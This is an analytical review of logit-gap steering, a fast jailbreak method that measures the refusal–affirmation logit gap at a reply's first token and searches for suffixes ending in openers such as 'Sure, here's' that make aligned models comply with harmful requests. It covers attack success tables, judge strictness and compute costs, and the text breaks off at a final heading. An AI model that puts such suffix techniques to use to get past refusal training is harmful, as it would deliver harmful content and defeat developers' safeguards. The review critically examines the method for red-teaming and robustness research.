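# Logit-gap steering: what a fast jailbreak method shows about how language models refuse

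## How a chat model refuses, and where logit-gap steering came from

Logit-gap steering is a method for measuring how strongly a chat model leans towards refusing a harmful request, and for finding short pieces of text that remove that leaning. It is a jailbreak, a way to make a model comply with requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Tung-Ling Li and Hongliang Liu began the work at the security company Palo Alto Networks and first posted it in June 2025. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) bases the method on the refusal–affirmation logit gap, a number that compares two scores inside the model when it picks the first word of its reply. The method also rests on a claim about what refusal consists of.

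### The first token of a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a model that reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the software picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the next run gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A chatbot generates its whole reply this way.

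The network does not compute those probabilities directly. It computes a logit for each token, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of a token = *e*^(its logit) ÷ (sum of *e*^(logit) over all tokens)

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so no token has a probability of zero. The divisor is the same for every token, so it cancels out in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. That ratio depends only on the difference between their logits.

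The simplest rule for picking a token is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable one every time. It doesn't need softmax, because the token with the largest logit is also the most probable one (Machine Learning Mastery, a tutorial site). The slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture describe greedy decoding as a "local argmax", the best choice at this step regardless of how the rest of the sentence turns out. Researchers who test attacks often use greedy decoding because the same input then always gives the same reply. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test suite for such attacks, follows this practice.

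In a chat, the model's input consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and a marker that opens the model's turn. The first decoding step is the point at which the model chooses the first token of its reply. Li and Liu compiled lists of tokens that typically open a refusal and tokens that typically open a compliant answer, by putting harmful, harmless and neutral queries to models and collecting the first tokens that came back. The gap is then

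gap = (highest logit among the refusal tokens) − (highest logit among the affirmative tokens)

Suppose that for a harmful request, the most likely refusal token has a logit of 14 and the most likely affirmative token has a logit of 8. The gap is 6, so the refusal token is *e*^6, or about 403, times as probable. If these two tokens hold nearly all the probability, the affirmative token has a probability of about 0.25%. Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities would start the reply with it about once in 400 tries, while greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would never do so.

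Suppose some added text lowers the refusal logit to 12 and raises the affirmative one to 9. The gap has halved to 3 and the ratio has dropped from 403 to about 20, but the greedy reply still opens with the same refusal. A model can therefore lose most of its margin without any visible change in what it writes, which is the main reason to measure the gap instead of just reading replies. At a gap of 0 the two tokens are equally probable. At −1 the affirmative token is 2.7 times as probable as the refusal token, so greedy decoding picks it unless some third token, on neither list, is more probable than both.

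### What safety training changes

A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token across a large body of text, and it has no particular habit of refusing. Developers train it further to produce an aligned model, which follows instructions but declines harmful ones.

In supervised fine-tuning, which Jurafsky and Martin call instruction tuning, developers continue the same next-token training on instructions paired with suitable responses. Training on a harmful request paired with a refusal raises the logits of the refusal's tokens, relative to the alternatives, in contexts that resemble the request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare pairs of replies, and the developers train a second model to predict which reply people will favor. The developers then adjust the chat model to make replies with high predicted scores more likely.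 If the raters favor refusals of harmful requests, this makes such refusals more likely too. Mazeika and colleagues call the result of such training a "refusal mechanism", by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

Neither kind of training takes a token out of the vocabulary, and neither has to erase what the base model learned about the subject of the request. The compliant reply stays available at a lower probability. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, made this the central point of its blog post about the paper. In Unit 42's *Logit-Gap Steering* the wording is that training "isn't actually eliminating the potential for a harmful response". (The post also has alignment training "introduce" refusal tokens, which is loose. The word "sorry" was in the vocabulary all along, and training changes its score.)

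This is correct as a statement about softmax, but it doesn't show that refusal is fragile. It would also be true of a model with a gap of 60 logits, where the refusal token would be about 10^26 times as probable as the competing token. Whether refusal is fragile depends on how wide the gap is in real models and whether a short piece of text can close it, which only experiments can show.

### Suffix attacks, and what counts as a success

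The experiments build on *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), in which Zou, Wang and colleagues left the user's harmful request unchanged and added an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that a program had chosen to make the model comply. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with an affirmative sentence restating the request. They reasoned that a model that has begun to agree will probably continue.

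GCG improves the suffix by swapping one token at a time. Trying every swap would take far too long, so the program first computes gradients, which estimate how much each swap would raise the probability of the affirmative opening. Because these estimates are rough, the program then runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps to measure the actual probabilities, keeps the best swap and repeats. Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix against many requests and several open models together, which produced suffixes that also worked on commercial systems whose internals they could not access. For 86.6% of test requests to GPT-3.5, at least one of their suffixes worked, compared with only 2.1% for Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, but GCG is still the usual baseline for newer suffix attacks and the main one Li and Liu use.

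Like GCG, logit-gap steering pushes the model toward an affirmative opening, but it doesn't use gradients. It needs only forward passes (ordinary runs of the model over an input), and it scores candidate text mainly by how far that text closes the gap at the first decoding step. Its target is therefore much narrower than GCG's. Zou and colleagues had considered targeting only the first token but decided against it for text models, because the added text might override the request. For example, an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke would make "sure" a very likely first word, but the reply would be a joke.

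That problem also affects how attacks are scored. Zou and colleagues defined a success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the harmful instruction, and noted that a human might have to judge it. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Neel Jain and colleagues used a simpler rule, which counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock phrases, such as apologies. That rule counts a joke or gibberish as a success, and it counts a fully compliant answer as a failure if the answer mentions that the activity is "illegal".

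Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates measured with rules of this type also changed by up to 30% depending on how many tokens of the reply the tester generated. They proposed three difficult cases that any automatic judge should handle before anyone relies on it: random harmless paragraphs, replies that carry out a different harmful request, and replies that refuse at first and then comply. Many earlier judges got these cases wrong. The third case matters for the logit gap because the first token points to a refusal even though the full reply is unsafe. The joke shows the opposite error, where the first token points to compliance but the full reply is harmless. The first token is decent evidence about the rest of a reply but doesn't settle it, so an attack that works on the first token needs a check on the full text. Li and Liu therefore report a "True" attack success rate, the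 share of harmful requests that get a reply judged both compliant and on topic.

Li and Liu measure it on two sets of requests. AdvBench comes from the GCG paper by Zou and colleagues, who describe it as 500 harmful instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and dangerous advice. The version Li and Liu use has 520. HarmBench has 510 behaviors, which its creators wrote after studying the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Li and Liu use only the 200 "standard" ones, which are plain requests of about a sentence, and leave out those that involve copyrighted text, images or a supporting passage of context.

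The second set is a useful check because Li and Liu searched for suffixes using requests from AdvBench. But it is not a very different test, because Mazeika and colleagues modeled the standard behaviors partly on AdvBench. They wrote the contextual behaviors because many simple requests are for things a search engine would find anyway. Success on either set shows that a model failed to refuse, but not how much harm its reply could do.

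### The paper, the blog post and the interests behind them

Li and Liu posted the first version on June 30, 2025. They presented it as an attack and described the jailbreaks as "efficient" in the title. Unit 42 then published its post, which Computer Newsletter Attack (2025), a digest of security links, listed on August 26. Unit 42 concluded from the results that relying only on a model's internal alignment is "an insufficient strategy", and that determined attackers will find ways through because of the "inherent, mathematical nature of the logit gap". It therefore recommended that companies add external protections and content filters.

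The first half of that claim is a fair reading of successful attacks on open models. The appeal to mathematics is weaker, because softmax guarantees only that a gap is finite, and a few words may not be enough to close it. The post also makes the paper harder to find, since it misstates the title and gives a preprint number from June 2024, a year before the paper existed.

*Grammatical errors make prompt injections more likely*, a short news report on the German technology site heise, simplifies the finding further, reducing it to bad grammar and very long sentences. But one of the paper's two search procedures builds its suffixes from grammatical phrases. The report also describes the work as prompt injection. That term usually means instructions that a third party has hidden in material the model reads, but in logit-gap steering the user adds text to their own request. It also presents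 logit-gap steering as the researchers' "solution" to the problem, although the method is a way of causing the problem.

In 2026 Li and Liu retitled the paper "A Forward-Pass Diagnostic for Alignment Robustness", and NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted it for that year. The fourth version, of October 2026, corrects much of the first and supersedes it. Among other things, it reports a much lower success rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b than Unit 42's post did. The paper still includes the search for suffixes, but Li and Liu now describe their contribution as the diagnostic framework and "not a new class of harm", arguing that GCG already breaks the same public models.

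Palo Alto Networks has a commercial stake in recommending external filters. It sells Prisma AIRS, which filters the inputs and outputs of AI systems, and the post that recommends such filters ends by calling this product the most comprehensive protection available. A second post, Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, looks back on logit-gap steering in August 2026 and makes the same pitch. This commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong. Mazeika and colleagues, who come mostly from universities and a nonprofit, also argue for combining filters with defenses inside the model, but they reason that the model should be robust because filters can fail. Palo Alto Networks puts less emphasis on that point.

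According to the paper's declaration, Li did the initial work at Palo Alto Networks and has since moved to Crusoe, which rents out computing power for AI. Crusoe supplied the computing for the additional experiments and for the reply to the conference's reviewers. Liu still works at Palo Alto Networks. Li and Liu declare no other competing interests and do not mention that Palo Alto Networks sells filters.

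Li and Liu state that they shared the suffixes with safety teams at Meta, Alibaba, Google, Mistral and OpenAI before submitting the final conference copy. The work had been public since June 2025, so this doesn't establish whether the companies were told before it was first published. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies before they published anything. Li and Liu don't list Anthropic, although they also tried their suffixes on its Claude Haiku 4.5, with little success. They put the supplementary files behind an acceptable-use agreement and released no new harmful requests, model weights or verbatim replies.

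## Measurements of the gap before and after safety training

### What closing the gap means

Write Δ₀ for the gap that a request starts with. Each token added after the request moves the gap up or down by some amount. If C is the total reduction that a suffix achieves, the remaining gap is

Δ = Δ₀ − C

Once the total reduction C exceeds the initial gap Δ₀, the affirmative token is more probable than the refusal token. For example, if the gap starts at 6 logits and three added tokens reduce it by 3, 2 and 1.5, it ends at −0.5, and the affirmative token is about 1.65 times as probable as the refusal token.

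The condition holds for every model by definition, because the measured effects of the tokens always add up to the difference between the first gap and the last. It becomes a substantive claim only when someone predicts those effects in advance, as one must when searching for suffixes.

A closed gap doesn't guarantee a harmful answer either, because the model can still refuse later in its reply or shift to a harmless subject.

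### Base models compared with aligned ones

Li and Liu measured the gap on all 520 AdvBench requests in the base and aligned versions of three small open models: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The last number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, aligned | Refusal token versus affirmative token at the aligned median |
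| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | 4.5 times as probable |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | about 330,000 times |
| gemma-2-2b | +2.4 | +14.8 | about 2.7 million times |

In each pair, the gap widened on between 97.5% and 99.8% of the 520 requests. The base Qwen model favored the affirmative token by about 45 to 1 at the median, and training reversed the preference. The base versions of Llama and Gemma already slightly favored the refusal token. This doesn't necessarily mean they were about to refuse, since words that open a refusal can also open many other sentences.

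Measuring the gap at the first decoding step is useful only if refusals begin there, as they did in 92.1% to 98.8% of cases. In the rest, the model opened with something else and declined later, so the first-step gap can be misleading.

Comparing an aligned model with its base model doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the aligned model has also been trained to follow instructions and write in a chat format. One of the paper's plots partly addresses this. In the aligned model, refusal tokens get higher logits after toxic prompts than after neutral ones, so the model has not simply become more likely to open all replies with those words.

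In the first version of the paper, Li and Liu stated the widening as an inequality (aligned gap ≥ base gap) and sketched a derivation. A token's logit is a weighted sum of the model's final activations, with separate weights for each token. If training rewards refusals, each update should push the weights of the refusal and affirmative tokens further apart, and repeated updates should converge on a wider gap. The fourth version keeps these steps almost word for word but presents them as a heuristic argument for an "empirical regularity".

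Demoting the inequality was right. Real training stops after a finite number of updates, penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, and changes parameters that many tokens share. Any of these could narrow the gap on a particular request. If the inequality was supposed to cover every request, the few requests on which the gap didn't widen are counterexamples.

### Whether training removes the behavior or suppresses it

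A wider gap is compatible with both. That a harmful reply keeps some probability doesn't show that any text will bring it out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, supply an argument for that missing step. They treat the probabilities that a model assigns to text as a mixture of two components, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

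P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights as evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. Each sentence that the ill-behaved component would have been more likely to produce multiplies that component's odds by roughly *e*^β, where β is a lower bound on the average difference between the two components per sentence. However small α is, enough such sentences will make the ill-behaved component dominate.

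The paper's first theorem gives a sufficient length, counted in sentences:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The number ε sets how close the model's average behavior must come to the ill-behaved level. Since α appears only inside a logarithm, training that makes a behavior a million times rarer adds only 13.8/β sentences to the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at about 20 for one behavior of Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model from Meta. At that value, the extra length would be less than a sentence. They also fed the model text from an ill-behaved version of it. A curve fitted to the results predicted that the model's behavior would turn bad after about three sentences, and it did so at about that length.

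The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The ill-behaved component must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and its text must remain distinguishable from the other component's however long the prompt grows. If training had removed the behavior completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply, so it can't prove that training only suppresses the behavior. The experiments are also indirect. Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy they had trained to misbehave in place of P₋. They tested agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are fairly different from giving instructions for a crime.

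Li and Liu present their method as a more practical, token-by-token relative of this work, but they describe the earlier work loosely. In the first version of their paper, they wrote of a "free-energy barrier" and said that the earlier method sets no bound on suffix length. The proof concerns mixture weights rather than energy, and the theorem does state a length. The earlier method's prompts are also whole sentences that display the unwanted behavior, whereas logit-gap steering searches for text that changes the relative scores of two possible first tokens.

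In a tentative result, Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times smaller for a pretrained model than for the aligned one. They conjecture that RLHF may make a behavior rarer but easier to elicit with the right prompt. If so, a wider gap might not take more effort to close.

### How the search scores a token

The effort depends on how far a piece of text can move the gap. To find text that moves it a long way, Li and Liu score each candidate token. The main term in the score is the gap closure, the amount by which the token shrinks the gap. The other two terms come from RLHF, which typically maximizes a predicted reward while penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score adds a reward term and subtracts a KL term. The KL term is meant to keep the text close to what the model would ordinarily produce.

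Computing the real quantities would take the base model's probabilities and the developer's private reward model. Li and Liu use stand-ins instead, which they build from a few logits, and these are largely the same logits that define the gap. Suppose a candidate token changes the affirmative logit by *a*, the refusal logit by *r* and the logit of a neutral reference token by *n*. The gap closure is then *a* − *r*. At the paper's equal weights, the reward stand-in minus the KL stand-in comes to *a* − *r* + *n*, and therefore

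score = (*a* − *r*) + (*a* − *r* + *n*) = 2(*a* − *r*) + *n*

Doubling a number for every candidate doesn't change their order. The stand-ins can affect the ranking only through *n*, which is a poor substitute for either reward or KL divergence. Adding the same constant to every logit would leave all the probabilities and a true KL divergence unchanged, but it would raise *n* by that constant.

This also explains a result that Li and Liu use to defend the score. They regressed the gap closure on the two stand-ins across the full vocabulary, found coefficients with the expected signs, and concluded that the stand-ins capture "real signals". The regression explained 18% to 47% of the variation, depending on the model. But the stand-ins contain the gap closure by construction, so such a relationship should be expected whether or not they track reward or KL divergence.

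The score picks out effective tokens, at least for the first position. On 100 AdvBench requests, the top-scoring candidate reduced the gap by an average of 4.76 logits on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 2.49 on gemma-2b (an earlier model than gemma-2-2b) and 2.12 on Llama-3.2-1B. A random choice from the same candidates reduced it by 1.01 on Llama and widened it on the other two. On Qwen, the top candidate's average reduction is three times the median gap. On Llama, closing the median gap would take about six such tokens if their effects added up.

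The paper's optimality proof assumes that the scores of individual tokens add up. It concerns a greedy search, which takes candidates from the highest score down and stops when their scores total at least the gap, Δ₀. With a gap of 6 and scores of 3, 2, 1.5 and 1, the search takes three tokens. Three is the minimum, because the two highest scores total only 5. The same reasoning works for any list of positive scores.

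The proof holds only if the scores stay fixed, but in a language model they change as text accumulates. A token that closes the gap by 3 logits directly after the request may do nothing after another token has already had the same effect. Li and Liu tested this by correlating each token's initial score with the reduction it achieved in its place in the suffix. The correlation was 0.60 on Gemma, 0.42 on Llama and 0.11 on Qwen, so the initial scores account for about 36%, 18% and 1% of the variation. On Qwen, then, the proof guarantees the shortest suffix only for scores that have almost nothing to do with the tokens' actual effects. The paper's first version already described the proof as only "a guiding heuristic". A suffix found this way may still work, but one has to run the model to find out.

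### How far the number depends on the token lists

The measured gap depends on which tokens count as refusals and which as affirmations. For the final version of the paper, Li and Liu responded to reviewers by recomputing the gap on 100 AdvBench requests with different token lists. The table gives the mean gap, with the share of requests that had a positive gap in brackets.

| Token lists | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | gemma-2b |
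| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As used in the paper | 4.4 (99%) | 12.7 (100%) | 14.3 (100%) |
| Expanded with synonyms | 4.4 (99%) | 12.7 (100%) | 14.3 (100%) |
| Minimal, three tokens of each kind | 1.8 (85%) | −0.3 (52%) | 0.9 (79%) |
| Leading spaces normalized | 0.9 (86%) | 5.2 (96%) | 2.1 (91%) |

Adding synonyms to the lists did not change the gap, because the highest-scoring tokens were already on them. With the minimal lists, Llama's mean gap falls from 12.7 to −0.3. Judged by that figure alone, the model would seem slightly more inclined to comply than to refuse. Removing affirmative tokens can only raise the gap or leave it unchanged, so the drop must come from removing refusal tokens. The short list probably lacks the token with which Llama usually begins a refusal.

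The last row concerns the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Many tokenizers treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one, and model families differ in which form they use at the start of a reply.

When the token lists change, the ranking of requests by gap size changes less than the gap values do. The rank correlation between the minimal and original lists is 0.82 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma, where it falls to 0.48 when the spaces are normalized. Li and Liu conclude that the gap is a diagnostic for use within a single model, that reports of it should give the exact tokens, and that its absolute size should not be compared naively across tokenizers.

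That advice applies to the paper's own figures, so Llama's median of 12.7 against Qwen's 1.5 is not evidence that Llama refuses more firmly. An appendix also reports gaps of 2 to 4 logits for Llama, using a method that compares one standard refusal opening with tokens from the discovered suffixes. The first version of the paper used that method over a wider range of model sizes and described Qwen's gap as "markedly higher" than Llama's, the reverse of the order in the base-versus-aligned comparison. The figures vary even for a single model. The aligned Qwen2.5-0.5B has a median gap of 1.5 over 520 requests and a mean gap of 4.4 over 100.

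Comparing a base model with its aligned version is more reliable, since the two normally share a tokenizer. The direction of the change is probably real, but its size depends on the lists, and so does whether a given logit margin counts as thin.

### Refusal pressure at the ends of sentences

Li and Liu also measured the gap at each token of a representative suffix on each of three models. The gap tended to shrink within a sentence and could widen again when the sentence ended. To study this pattern, they subtracted each suffix token's logit after a neutral greeting from its logit after a harmful request. They treat this difference as a rough substitute for the reward signal in training. The difference rose and fell in a saw-tooth pattern, dropping around sentence-ending punctuation.

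The first version of the paper explained the drops by saying that "safety filters are re-invoked" at punctuation. These models have no separate filter, so if the pattern comes from training, it is a learned tendency for refusal to become more likely again where one sentence ends and another could begin.

For the later version, Li and Liu checked the pattern against two external reward models, using Llama-3.2-1B and 50 AdvBench requests. The safety score from a PKU-Alignment model, trained on human preferences to score harmfulness, typically fell by 0.75 at sentence boundaries and rose by 0.25 in mid-sentence. Their own measure also dropped at the boundaries, with a median of 16.0 logits compared with 21.1 elsewhere. A general reward model from Skywork, trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, showed no significant difference. They infer that the effect is specific to safety training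 and does not reflect a general preference for fluent or helpful text.

The evidence for this is weaker than the *p*-values suggest. They are very small (about 10⁻⁸ for the paper's own measure and 10⁻²³ for the PKU model), but the test treats 1,850 token positions as independent observations. These positions come from a single suffix of about 38 tokens, repeated after 50 requests, so the same few sentence endings recur 50 times. Also, neither external model was used to train Llama, so their scores indicate how a reward model might respond to such text, not how Meta's did. Running the same suffix through the base model would be a more direct test, because a dip that also appeared there could not have come from safety training.

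## Attack trials: success, cost and the models tested

### Suffixes from small models, tried on large ones

Li and Liu searched for suffixes only on the smallest model they used from each family: Llama-3.2-1B, gemma-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used the first 50 AdvBench requests to build eight suffixes per family, four from grammatical phrases and four from short runs of high-scoring tokens. Each suffix ends with an affirmative opener, a phrase such as "Here's" or "Sure, here's" that might begin a compliant answer. They then tried the suffixes, unchanged, on 13 models from the same families, all from 2024 or 2025, with up to 72 billion parameters.

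An uncensored version of Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was on the topic of the request. A request counts as broken by the eight-suffix ensemble if at least one of the suffixes gets a reply that is on topic and not a refusal. The table gives AdvBench success rates on eight of the models for this ensemble and for two others that Li and Liu built for comparison, one from random text and one from GCG suffixes, each with an opener attached.

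| Model | Opener alone, one try | Random text, eight tries | GCG, eight tries | Logit-gap steering, eight tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5% | 24.6% | 55.0% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.7% | 88.7% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 68.7% | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| gemma-2b | 13.9% | 27.9% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
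| gemma-7b | 14.8% | 27.3% | 61.0% | 56.3% |
| gemma-3-27b | 16.5% | 8.1% | 12.3% | 37.9% |
| Mean of all 13 models | 35.0% | 54.4% | 64.7% | 76.9% |

A suffix found on a model with half a billion parameters can therefore work on one over a hundred times larger, though often less well. Size alone doesn't explain how well a model resists the attack. Within Qwen2.5, the ensemble's success rate falls from 95.2% to 37.9% as the models grow, but within Llama it falls only slightly. The ensemble also succeeded on 91.5% of requests to Qwen3-32B, which is newer than Qwen2.5-72B but less than half its size.

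The suffixes worked about as well on new requests as on the ones used to find them. The ensemble's success rate averaged 75.8% on the 50 requests that Li and Liu had searched with and 77.0% on the other 470. The HarmBench average was also 75.8%, although the attack succeeded much more often against gemma-3-27b on HarmBench (57.5%) than on AdvBench (37.9%).

### One try against eight

The first version of the paper reported "one-shot" success rates of 80% to 100%. Those figures counted a request as broken if any of eight suffixes worked on it, but each baseline used only one suffix. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had reported the two kinds of figure separately. On GPT-3.5, their best single suffix worked on 47.4% of requests, while their ensemble of suffixes worked on 86.6%.

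In the current version of the paper, every method gets eight tries. On average, a single try succeeds on 31.7% of AdvBench requests with random text, 31.0% with GCG and 31.0% with logit-gap steering. The methods differ clearly only when counting the best of the eight tries, which raises the success rate to 54.4% for random text, 64.7% for GCG and 76.9% for logit-gap steering.

The benefit of trying eight suffixes depends on how often they fail on the same requests. If each suffix succeeds on 31% of requests and all eight succeed and fail together, the ensemble also succeeds on 31%. If their failures are independent, all eight fail on 0.69^8 of requests, or about 5%, so the ensemble succeeds on 95%. To measure where each method falls between these extremes, Li and Liu correlated the successes and failures of every pair of suffixes. The average correlation was 0.54 for random text, 0.40 for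 GCG and 0.22 for their own suffixes.

The paper acknowledges that some of this variety comes from how the ensembles were built. Its eight suffixes come from two search procedures with four selection rules each, while the eight GCG suffixes differ only in their random seed. A GCG ensemble with varied target sentences might do as well. The matched test therefore supports a narrower claim than the first version made: this set of eight covers more requests than eight runs of GCG, but a typical suffix in the set is no better than random text with an opener.

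Much of a single try's success comes from the opener, "Sure, here's". Used alone, it averages 35.0% across the 13 models, slightly more than the average try with any of the three methods. Li and Liu's main table shows one suffix from each of their two procedures. The phrase-based suffix averages about 42%, a modest gain over the opener, and the token-based one does worse than the opener, at about 30%. The added text matters most on models that resist the opener. On Qwen2.5-72B, for example, the opener worked on 5.2% of requests and the phrase-based suffix on 15.4%.

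GCG's ensemble has a higher success rate than Li and Liu's on gemma-2b and gemma-7b, and they don't have a settled explanation. The opener may be part of the reason, since their suffixes end in "Here's" and the GCG ones in "Sure, here's". When they switched their own suffixes to the longer opener and reran both models, their ensemble's success rate on gemma-7b rose from 58.7% to 71.5%, while on gemma-2b it rose less, from 72.9% to 79.6%. The software setup for that run was different, as the higher starting figures show, so it doesn't settle which ensemble would do better if both were tested again.

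The overall lead also varies by model family, averaging 19.1 percentage points over GCG on the Qwen models, 7.8 on Llama and 4.2 on Gemma. A significance test across the 13 models gives *p* = 0.003, but models from one family share training data and design, so they are not independent. Li and Liu point out that no simple sign test could reach significance with only three families. On HarmBench, GCG and random text both beat logit-gap steering on the two smallest Llama models.

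### How strict the judge is

On Qwen2.5-72B, at least one suffix avoided a refusal on 61.4% of AdvBench requests, but that share falls to 37.9% when the reply must also stay on topic. The topic check is still lenient, because the judge may accept a reply that contains any information on the subject of the request, and a vague or harmless reply could meet that standard.

Li and Liu labeled 300 replies themselves, without seeing which attack had produced each one. Their labels agreed well with the judge's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Because they used the same two criteria as the judge, this shows that the judge follows the criteria but doesn't test whether the criteria capture harm.

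Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a separate sample of 300, was stricter. It confirmed 72.7% of the replies that the first judge had called successes and accepted 9.3% of those it had called failures. Applying these rates to the ensemble gives

(0.769 × 0.727) + (0.231 × 0.093) ≈ 0.58

which is the paper's estimate of 58.0% under the stricter judge, down from 76.9%. GCG drops to 50.3% and random text to 43.8%. Li and Liu take comfort in the unchanged order of the three methods, but the order couldn't have changed. They put all three figures through the same formula, and that formula always turns a higher rate into a higher rate. Only a fresh judgment of each method's replies would show whether Gemini ranks them the same way. The 58.0% is rough for another reason too: the conversion rates describe single replies, while an ensemble success may rest on several replies, any of which could survive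 a second look.

### Whether closing the gap explains success

If the gap is a good diagnostic, text that closes it further should succeed more often. On the three small models, Li and Liu measured the gap that remained after a bare "Sure", a GCG suffix, a random string of matching length and one of their own suffixes. Their own suffixes left the lowest median gap, and across the four kinds of text, a lower gap went with a higher success rate.

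The method selects text that closes the gap, so some such pattern was likely. The paper replies that the pattern also holds for the random string and for "Sure", neither of which was optimized for the gap. Its discussion section says this rules out an artifact. An appendix more cautiously calls the result an internal consistency check and says a real test would need attacks optimized for something unrelated.

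The appendix is more convincing, because each model has only four data points, one for each kind of text, and other differences between the texts could produce the same order. The main trials also include an awkward result for Llama-3.2-1B, where random text with an opener succeeded on 67.5% of requests, more than either featured suffix (63.3% and 48.9%).

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect. Li and Liu built suffixes from a shortlist of likely tokens, either taking the highest-scoring candidate at each step or picking one at random. They added the same opener to both kinds of suffix and tried them on 50 requests.

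| Model | Extra gap closure from the top-scoring first token, in logits | Success, random picks | Success, top-scoring picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.1 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.6 | 38.0% | 40.0% |
| gemma-2b | 3.9 | 11.3% | 10.0% |

The figures for extra closure come from the earlier test of first tokens on 100 requests. The extra closure is largest on Qwen, where the top-scoring picks gained two percentage points, or one request in 50, and smallest on Llama, where they gained ten. Several more logits of closure at the first added token made little visible difference on two of the three models, perhaps because the opener at the end accounts for most of the effect whatever comes before it. But a sample this small can't rule out a moderate benefit.

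### What a search costs

Li and Liu measure compute in forward-pass equivalents, or runs of the model. Their search uses about 21,200 runs to score candidates and 4,800 to order the pieces. The total for all eight suffixes of a family is 26,000 runs, or about two minutes on one A100, an Nvidia data-center chip. They put a GCG search for a single suffix at 3.25 million runs, or 5.2 hours. That is 125 times as many runs.

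The paper also gives a much smaller ratio. For the eight-try comparison, Li and Liu used nanoGCG, a lighter implementation, at about 64,000 passes per run. Seven runs come to roughly 450,000, which is 17 times the cost of their own search. (The eighth GCG suffix already existed. Adding another run for it would make the ratio about 20.)

The first version of the paper put GCG at 4.1 million passes, which is 500 steps × 128 candidates × 64. The 64 appears to be the number of replacement tokens that GCG shortlists for each position. If so, it shouldn't be in the product, because in the algorithm that Zou and colleagues published, the shortlist only limits which swaps can enter the batch, and the model runs once for each swap in the batch. Without that factor, the count is 64,000, the same as for a nanoGCG run.

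A search for a universal suffix does need a third factor, the number of requests, because it scores each swap on every request it is optimizing against. With 50 requests, 500 × 128 × 50 gives 3.2 million passes, close to the current version's figure for the original GCG. Li and Liu say all their GCG runs used the first 50 AdvBench requests. If the nanoGCG runs worked on one request at a time, the ratio of 17 is about right. If they scored every swap on all 50, each run would also have taken about 3.2 million passes, and 17 would be far too low. The saving is large either way, but its size depends mostly on how many requests GCG optimizes against at once.

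Forward passes are themselves a rough unit, since a pass through a large model or a long input costs more than a pass through a small one. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) makes the case for counting floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation, because running times can vary by orders of magnitude with the chip and the batching. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports such counts for several attacks on Llama 3.1 8B:

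| Operation | Floating-point operations |
| --- | --- |
| One step of AutoDAN, which uses a model to mutate whole prompts | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| One step of GCG | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| One step of PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt | 9.7 × 10^13 |
| Generating one more reply of 256 tokens | 3.8 × 10^12 |

Li and Liu did not compare their method with AutoDAN, PAIR or TAP, a related attack that searches a tree of rewritten prompts. The omission matters because GCG uses so much computation that it is an easy baseline to beat. The title of the 2023 paper that introduced PAIR refers to jailbreaks in twenty queries. Twenty PAIR steps would take about 1.9 × 10^15 operations, roughly 85 times fewer than the 1.65 × 10^17 for 500 steps of GCG. PAIR produces a prompt for one request and not a reusable suffix, so the methods aren't equivalent, but a hundredfold reduction in computation compared with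 GCG is less unusual than it sounds.

Based on the last row of the table, generating one more reply takes about 1/87 as much compute as one GCG step. Sampling eight replies to the plain opener would therefore add little compute, and it would serve as a control for the eight-try results by showing how much of the ensemble's gain a person could get just by asking again.

An attacker gains little from finding a universal suffix in two minutes rather than 5.2 hours, because they need to find it only once. The speed is more useful to a developer who wants to repeat the measurement on every new version of a model.

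### Models from other developers

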